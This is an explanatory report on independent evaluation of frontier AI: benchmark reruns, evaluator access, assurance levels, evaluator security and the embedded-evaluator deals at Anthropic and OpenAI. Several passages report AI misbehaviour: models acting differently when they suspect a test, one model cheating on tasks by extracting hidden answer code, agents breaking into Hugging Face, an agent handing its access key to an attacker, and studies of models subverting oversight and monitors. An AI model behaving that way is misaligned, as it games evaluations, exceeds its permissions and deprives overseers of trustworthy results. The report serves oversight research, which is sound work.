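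In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. More votes can correct a lucky score, but here they would only have measured the customised version's popularity more precisely, without giving users any information about the version they could download.

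Arena's current rules deal fairly well with both problems. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a privately tested model gets only a preliminary score until it has received enough new votes after its release. This rule is broader than the one Arena promised in its first reply to the study, which applied the label only when a developer tested more than 10 models at once, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough. A developer that wants a score for a model just before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

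Developers may still test several versions privately, as far as Arena's capacity allows, and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Willison criticised Arena's first response for ignoring the hidden scores, which he said would help people understand how well developers are doing. The leaderboard doesn't let readers distinguish a developer that needed 27 attempts to produce one popular model from a developer that needed two.

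None of these problems depended on developers paying Arena for evaluations. The study's data end in April 2025, and Arena introduced its first commercial product that September, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). During the study period, Arena was a project that had grown out of the University of California, Berkeley, yet it let developers hide scores. People running a benchmark funded entirely by donations could make the same mistake.

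Arena now has a financial conflict as well. It sells detailed evaluations to developers and other companies, and by June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that it raised the money in October from investors who valued it at $3.1 billion. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that customers pay by usage rather than by subscription, so a developer that disliked its ranking could cut its spending quickly. There is no evidence that Arena favours paying customers. Outsiders can check part of its work because it publishes its ranking code and some of its data, but they can't check the private results.

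### When outsiders repeat a developer's test

The most direct way to look for bias in AI evaluations is to repeat a developer's test and compare the scores. Epoch AI retested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath and got a score less than half of OpenAI's. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, describes a similar case in which Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's earlier model o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter says OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but that made it meaningless to compare o1 with other systems on the leaderboard.

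Two large gaps, both at OpenAI, are not enough to estimate how much developers usually overstate their scores. People are also more likely to write about a rerun when the result is surprising than when it matches the developer's score. Reuel and colleagues' larger collection avoids some of this selection bias, but it rarely includes enough detail about the test settings to show whether the developer chose favourable ones.

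Developers' reports make such comparisons needlessly hard. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. The developer ran all the competing models under the same conditions as its own in only eight of them. In 22, it copied some or all of its competitors' scores from other reports, which is sometimes unavoidable because a developer can't run a competitor's model. But if a developer gives its own model more attempts or better instructions than the competitor had, the difference between their scores can be misleading even when both scores are accurate. Only eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

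When both models are publicly available, a simple remedy is for one outsider to run them under the same settings. The outsider would still have to choose those settings, and a choice that suits one model may handicap the other. Publishing results under two or three reasonable settings would show readers whether the ranking depends on that choice.

### What carries over to AI

Like drug companies, AI developers can choose which questions their tests ask, and they can do so more easily. A drug company has to pay for a new trial for each new question, whereas a developer can run its model on dozens of existing benchmarks in a few days and put the best results in its announcement. Results are also easier to withhold in AI, because a developer can create and discard a test in an afternoon without patients or a regulator knowing about it. Drug regulators have partly dealt with this problem by making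 companies register trials before they begin. AI evaluators could do the same by publishing a short plan that lists the model version, the benchmarks and the number of attempts, then reporting every result the plan promised.

A frontier AI developer can also drop an evaluator, just as a factory in Gujarat could drop an auditor, but the effects are harder to predict. Audits in Gujarat had become so cheap that auditors could hardly afford to do them properly. By contrast, most AI evaluators are specialists who want other researchers to respect them, which might make them less willing to invent a result. But evaluating AI takes more judgement than reading a pollution instrument, so an evaluator can favour a client in close calls without inventing anything.

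For these reasons, it would be a mistake to apply the 29% of false readings in Gujarat or the 1.27 from the drug trials to AI. There is too little evidence from AI evaluations to estimate a separate figure. Most of it compares developers' own scores with outsiders' scores, which is evidence about developers testing themselves. Measuring the effect of payment would require comparing outside evaluators paid by the developer with similar evaluators who weren't, on the same model and test. The FrontierMath retest is a reason not to guess the result, since OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and Epoch AI still published the lower score.

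An experiment like the one in Gujarat could provide that number. If several developers agreed, researchers could randomly divide a set of planned evaluations into two groups. The developer would choose and pay the evaluator as usual in one group, while a fund would assign the evaluator and pay the same fee in the other. A separate team would then repeat every test without knowing which group it came from, and count how often the evaluator had wrongly passed the model. Repeating a test on a model that is still available costs little more than the computing time and the graders, so the team could repeat all the tests instead of a 20% sample.

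If changing who pays and chooses the evaluator had as large an effect as the whole package of changes in Gujarat, which cut wrong passes from 29% to 5%, researchers would need about 35 evaluations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were half as large, they would need about 190 in each group. That is too many for frontier safety tests, which are slow and expensive. A study of that size would be much more practical for tests of professional work, where a single benchmark can cover many products and a fund could assign different evaluators to different products.

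## What access evaluators need and how it can be given safely

An independent evaluator can still misjudge a model it can't examine properly. How much access it needs depends on what it is testing. A law firm can learn most of what it needs to know about whether a product drafts sound contracts by using the product. A government checking whether a model could help someone attack a power grid has to test the model with its safeguards switched off, and developers have good reasons to limit who gets that version.

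### What each kind of access is for

The public interface is the app or paid service that any customer can use. Evaluators can use it to check claims about the product on sale, with almost no added risk for the developer. It is enough for most tests of professional work, provided the developer allows a large number of questions and doesn't change the model during the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that usage limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for a reliable result. Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities.

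To get around the second problem, a developer can provide a version without safeguards. This is usually a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse, with the separate filters on questions and answers turned off. Refusals then no longer get in the way when an evaluator checks the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. However, a dishonest evaluator or a thief could use this version for a real attack. Accidents also happen. OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests at two outside partners.

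Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from customers. An evaluator who can read it can check whether a model that did badly was unable to do the task or underperformed deliberately. The evaluator can also check whether the model suspected it was being tested, which can change the result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers deleted the model's reasoning about being tested, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the reasoning, which takes more access than reading it. Developers mainly worry that a competitor could train its own model on leaked reasoning.

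Fine-tuning is extra training on examples that the evaluator chooses. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can check whether its safety training survives an attempt to remove it. This check matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. If the attempt succeeds, the evaluator has to keep the examples from leaking, because others could use them to strip away the safeguards.

Some developers have also shown evaluators the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can see the probabilities and knows which answer to look for can calculate its chance directly. But Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have used the same probabilities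 to work out details of a model's size and design.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the values it computes while handling a question. Access to these lets an evaluator check whether a model is concealing something that never appears in its text. According to Apollo Research, when Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model suspected a test but didn't mention it. The model stated the suspicion in only 0.8% of cases, so an outside evaluator with only the reasoning text would have missed most of these suspicions.

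Weights are also the most dangerous thing to lose, because a thief can run them without any of the developer's filters. Evaluators can work without taking a copy by sending instructions for a measurement to the developer's servers and getting back only the results. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

Transcripts and results from the developer's own tests let an outsider check whether the developer ran them properly and reported them fairly. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI attributed one score on disallowed content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. The explanation is plausible, and someone with the transcripts could probably confirm it quickly, but a reader of the system card can't. Transcripts can contain details about pathogens or ways around safeguards, so developers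 may want to redact them. Sometimes developers offer a written assurance instead of the transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR an assurance, which METR had to take on trust, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

Training records cover the data a model learned from and the methods the developer used. They let an evaluator check whether the developer removed dangerous material, or whether a promised fix deals with the cause of misbehaviour. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed that independent investigators search training data for similar behaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported. Investigators could also remove parts of the data and see whether a retrained model still misbehaved. These records are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research suggests that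 an outsider review them and report only the conclusion. This would protect the secrets, but readers could judge the conclusion only by the reviewer's reputation.

Staff interviews are the best way to find out whether a company follows its own rules. For example, a policy may require the safety team to approve each release, while the engineers know that the approval always arrives a day after the release. Interviews take staff time, and an evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally reveal one developer's information to another.

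One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. In its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR could describe what the agents did by reading what they had written, but it couldn't test what else the main model involved would have done, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This rule is sensible because the developer knows best what its testers relied on, though Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from it. The rule would help less at a company whose own testers did very little.

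### How thin access leads to wrong results

An evaluator with too little time may miss a dangerous ability, which is called a false negative. If a model can complete a harmful task in 5% of attempts, an evaluator with time for ten attempts will miss the ability about 60% of the time, while one with time for 100 will miss it less than 1% of the time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems in three weeks or less, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that broke.

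Limited access can also lead an evaluator to overestimate what a model can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An evaluator who saw only which answers passed would have reported something like the higher figure.

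METR had good access for this evaluation, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, but still didn't consider any of its figures robust. Even its preferred estimate ranged from 5 to 40 hours. Access helps evaluators avoid some errors, but they also need tasks that a model can't pass by cheating.

Longer access also has a drawback. A developer may keep changing the model during a month of testing, so the evaluator's report describes a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues reviewed existing research and company practice instead of running an experiment, so their paper can't show how often either kind of error occurs. Researchers could measure this by giving several teams the same model with different amounts of access and comparing what the teams find.

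### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much the evaluator saw and how much it took on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the later dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Feasible from |
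|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems and company practices, over months | That the parts it sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
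| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade them | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor can question several versions of a model, read their reasoning and talk to a few key staff, which is enough to find glaring problems. At AAL-2, auditors also repeat some of the company's tests, read records of its decisions and interview people across departments, so they can catch carelessness and selective reporting. AAL-3 auditors may examine anything in the company. AAL-4 adds surprise inspections and checks on the computing hardware, and might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

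AAL-1 is clearly feasible today, and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly at this level. Evaluators have also done parts of an AAL-2 audit. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and its staff have attacked the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The embedded evaluators whom both companies agreed to host this autumn could get closer to a full AAL-2 audit.

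The two highest levels depend on tools that don't yet work well enough. One is a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power, so that a secret training run would show up as a gap. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company fund the work. Accenture's team could therefore spend five years inside Anthropic with an employee's access and still not reach AAL-3 if Anthropic paid for the audit.

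### Testing a claim that a model refuses

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help people break into computer networks. At AAL-1, an auditor might write 300 such requests and find that the model refuses all of them. The auditor could then be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than 1% of similar requests. But attackers keep rephrasing a request until something works, rather than choosing their wording at random, so the auditor has to try rephrasing requests too.

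Testing this way, the UK institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This showed that the safeguards didn't hold, but a configuration problem later kept the institute from checking OpenAI's fix. AAL-1 is therefore much better for disproving a claim about refusals than for confirming one. The auditor also has to trust the developer to give customers the tested version.

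AAL-2 auditors could remove the safeguards one at a time to learn whether the model itself refuses requests or a filter blocks most of them. If nearly all the protection came from the filter, a fault in it would leave the model with little protection. The auditors could also repeat some of the developer's tests, ask about past incidents and compare statistical patterns in the model's answers with those of the version on sale. They could then say that the product refused the tested requests under stated conditions and that the developer had reported its results fairly. They might still miss a version with weaker filters that the developer had built for one large customer.

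An AAL-3 audit would cover that customer's version, and automatic monitoring would alert the auditors if somebody loosened a filter after the release. A company determined to deceive them could tamper with the monitoring. AAL-4 auditors would check the hardware and logs for tampering and for a hidden copy running without safeguards.

No assurance level can prove that a system has no jailbreaks. Going from AAL-1 to AAL-4 mostly increases confidence that the auditors saw the whole, real system, while finding a new jailbreak depends on their skill and time. For a claim about hacking, AAL-2 seems a reasonable minimum, because a safeguard is of little use if the developer can change it the day after the test. A law firm checking a contract tool could usually manage with much less assurance.

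### Protecting the developer and the evaluator

Companies already let outsiders see valuable secrets. Before a merger, a "clean team" may study both companies' confidential figures, but its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. AI developers could give evaluators similar access to training records. Evaluators could read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, work on company laptops, and use accounts that show only what the job requires and expire when it ends.

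On-site work protects the developer more than it protects the evaluator, because the evaluator's questions pass through the developer's laptops and network. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides need protection, since evaluators have holdout sets to keep secret.

A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer chip, could let an evaluator test a developer's model without either party seeing what the other has put in. Only the agreed results would come out. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Running a frontier model this way would take a lot more engineering. Until then, an evaluator can limit the damage from showing its questions to the developer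 by keeping some back for a later test.

Secrets can leak through people as well as computers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background and reference checks for new staff, followed by one-to-one training in which a colleague asks them awkward questions. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers testing it see its answers. It warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens. It also warns them about telling people that METR doesn't have access to a model, since a listener can then work out which models it does have.

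Non-disclosure agreements add a legal penalty for leaks. They suit trade secrets such as a model's design or release date, but they should also state what the evaluator may always publish.

### When attackers target the evaluator

METR's rules looked thorough, and an outside certification supported them. Within about a month of publishing the rules, METR had the first of two security incidents, which it later described in useful detail (METR, 2026).

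In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key, which the agent gave. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 in model usage, as much as Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for the cost of a whole AAL-1 audit.

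METR was slow to notice, partly because it is used to heavy traffic and strange error messages. The developer had also given METR free usage, so no bill arrived and the key had no spending limit.

In May, other attackers tried stolen passwords, sent staff fraudulent messages and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some data from sensitive models had ended up in it. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR, which paid a reward.

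METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual usage. These are good changes, but developers will reasonably ask why some came so late. An evaluator that tests models from several companies is an attractive target, because a single break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

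The incidents are a weaker argument for keeping evaluators out. Brundage and colleagues point out that at least two frontier developers have also had AI research secrets stolen. METR's practice of keeping sensitive material separate also seems to have worked in March, when the stolen key gave access only to public models. A developer could reasonably insist on an independent security check before sharing an unreleased model, and a fund or government that wants small evaluators to do this work should pay for their security.

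### Legal routes to access

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most capable models, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues interpret best practice as including access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version of the model without safeguards. In their reading, the state of the art adds fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each answer, and a more innovative arrangement would add access to the model's internals and the developer's full test reports.

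They acknowledge that others may read the code differently. Since best practice depends on what developers generally accept, a developer might also defend giving evaluators little access by pointing out that its competitors offer no more. The code is clearer about time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets stronger rules for evaluations that the Commission carries out or orders. The Commission published a draft in March and adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also make the developer switch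 off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, which gives its questions a protection that most private evaluators lack.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation*, Uuk (2026) welcomed these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. He also complained that the draft set no minimum length for an evaluation, didn't require the Commission to publish its findings and didn't clearly cover versions without safeguards. The adopted rules on access still set no minimum length and don't mention versions without safeguards, though access equal to an employee's should usually include them.

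When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to check their security and consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests, a requirement Uuk had found missing from the draft. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable while qualified experts are scarce.

Other researchers test models without asking the developer. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak could lose their account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or from the company, that this won't happen to people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. The rules might require them to report a dangerous flaw privately first and to stay away from other users' data. METR's treatment of the researcher who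 found its exposed database illustrates the attitude behind such a promise.

Some developers invite this kind of testing for particular risks. Transformer reported that OpenAI has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards. But a company that invites testing also decides which flaws count. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours. They would limit these to people who follow established good practice, so that someone who causes real harm can't escape liability by calling it research.

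A safe harbour could be especially useful for testing professional work, because the people best placed to notice a bad answer are often practitioners who have no contract with the developer. A pharmacist who tricks a medical model into recommending a lethal dose should be able to report it without risking a lawsuit. The pharmacist could still test only the public version, and the developer wouldn't have to share the training records that might explain the mistake.

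## The terms evaluators work under

An evaluator working inside a developer may learn a great deal, but its contract determines how much of that it can share. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 show how much these contracts vary.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September and promised that Anthropic would accept them without waiting for its competitors. In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

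The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires much less of companies than employee-like access would. By Anthropic's account, the companies that signed it pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could arguably keep that promise by hiring a consultancy to test a finished model for a week. An employee who notices something odd in a training record can often open the next file without asking, while an outside tester has to request it and explain why.

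OpenAI announced its own agreements in November and presented them as fulfilling the Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but fall short of the pledge. He still welcomes them, since nobody forced OpenAI to let these evaluators in.

### Five agreements

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

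| Evaluator | Length and staff | Scope | Payment | Developer's powers | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks for its November report, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff; six people on site by October | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | None, but free tokens | Redact non-public information, but not veto a report | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
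| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Whether models subvert safeguards and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo generally asks for market rates | Redact confidential information; confirm or decline to confirm what employees said | Two reports, including how redactions limited them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | None, but free computing | Approve staff; grant or refuse further access; redact non-public information | Results on released models, and which requests OpenAI refused |
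| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitoring systems | None | Redact confidential information; request delays | Its own findings |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of researchers | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors | Redact confidential information; request delays | Some findings as the work progresses |

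METR has the best terms of the five evaluators at Anthropic. Its staff use company equipment and internal tools, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic gives its other evaluators more limited publication rights, so Accenture, which it pays, may not be able to publish as freely.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase doesn't cover other runs. If the misbehaviour began in an earlier experiment, METR might see it but be unable to trace its origin.

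Goodfire's agreement looks more like consulting than independent evaluation. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weak support for any claim by OpenAI that outsiders have checked them.

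### How OpenAI limits access

Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. But Transluce says this is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access.

OpenAI says it gives less access because assessors should receive it "based on what each evaluation needs". This is good standard security practice, because someone who steals an evaluator's password can reach only a few systems. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The screening is easy to justify, but a developer could also use it to exclude someone it considers too critical.

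Granting access according to need is difficult because an evaluator often can't know what it needs until it has looked around. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who had asked only for the finished model would have had no reason to request the right training records.

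Apollo called employee-equivalent access necessary in that article, then accepted less from OpenAI seven weeks later. Apollo plans to investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether subversion has happened during OpenAI's internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, has since complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported on 4 December. Researchers at a group called Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

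OpenAI can reply that this is a pilot and that it is providing models, training records, monitoring information, computing power and staff support. Apollo also has plenty of time. If its six staff work full-time for four months, they will spend 24 person-months, almost four times what METR spent on its November report about Anthropic. But extra staff can't examine training runs they aren't allowed to see. If Apollo finds no subversion in one part of one model's training, OpenAI shouldn't cite the result as evidence about its models in general.

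Apollo was probably still right to accept OpenAI's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal, and Apollo has already used that right to criticise OpenAI. If Apollo had refused, the public would have learned less about both OpenAI's models and its terms.

### Redactions, delays and refusals

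That right is a change from OpenAI's earlier contracts. The excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 require an assessor to keep secret "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", the assessor's own work product and any output from an unreleased model. An assessor who thought the conditions were too restrictive would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to describe them.

METR's arrangements have also improved. For its report on four developers in early 2026, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. At Anthropic this autumn, METR could tell readers whether the company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

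Under the new terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is welcome but will be hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor missed 40% of the dangerous actions in a test. OpenAI could fairly argue that publishing the figure would help attackers, but removing it would also spare OpenAI bad publicity. Apollo could still tell readers that it had evidence of a weakness in monitoring and that OpenAI had removed the details, but readers wouldn't learn how many of the dangerous actions the monitor had missed.

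Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep these models secret, because test results could reveal to competitors what it will release next. But an unreleased model can cause harm outside the company, for instance by escaping a test environment. The public will have to rely on how OpenAI responds to Transluce's private findings about such a model.

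Those findings will at least reach people above the team under review, because OpenAI will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or go directly to the committee. This helps protect against a middle manager who wants to hide a problem. It would help less if the board and executives agreed to hide it, because no outside arbitrator can overrule them.

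OpenAI's rules also let it ask evaluators to delay publication. If an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, the company needs time to fix the safeguard before attackers read the report. The delay becomes harmful when it lasts past the model's release, because buyers and regulators may make decisions without the result. A fixed limit, such as 30 days with an extension only for a flaw that OpenAI is still repairing, would protect users without letting the company block publication indefinitely.

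### METR's November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redactions work in practice. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help to build better models could soon advance too quickly for people to check each new one.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Amodei made his pledge. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain about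 this estimate and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

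METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. That would be a modest improvement, so it matters a lot whether the 80% is right.

METR could state these main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. This is broader than the power to require redactions of "certain sensitive findings", which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

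Anthropic says the missing information could help other developers advance faster. This is plausible, because competitors would value a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace. If faster AI development is dangerous, keeping that account secret makes the public a little safer. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more in any given redaction.

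Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

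### What a reader can infer

The benchmark result of 1.9 is close to METR's overall estimate, so a reader who accepts the benchmark data but doubts METR's judgement would still conclude that Anthropic has probably sped up. That reader would have much less reason to believe the 80% figure, because benchmark scores can show that a company is moving faster but not how much of the speedup is due to AI rather than to more staff, more computing power or better ideas.

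Readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion. Suppose METR had ten pieces of evidence, seven that suggested a large acceleration and three that didn't, and Anthropic redacted six. The remaining four could all support METR's conclusion, or three of them could contradict it. The published report would look convincing in the first case and weak in the second, even though METR had seen the same evidence in both.

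Readers have to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty, because they can't see the redacted evidence and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. If any competent person would have drawn the same conclusion from that evidence, readers would need to trust only METR's honesty, and the redactions would matter less.

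Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued six weeks earlier that the public shouldn't have to do this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but she wants outsiders to see enough evidence to judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. She argues that companies could then copy each other's safety methods, independent scientists could help write safety standards, and readers could tell good evaluators from incompetent or too friendly ones. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close to this ideal, since a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could.

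The November report is much further from it, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safety practices, such as how often a monitor fails, because everyone benefits when competitors learn to build better monitors. It is weaker for evidence about how to do research faster. Anthropic may well be right to keep some of that from its competitors, but that isn't a reason to withhold it from all public bodies.

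One solution would be to show the unredacted report to the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models. The institute could then say publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions, without revealing the evidence itself. Another would be to let redactions expire. Some of OpenAI's earlier contracts ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and facts about the pace of research in 2026 will probably be of little use to competitors by 2028.

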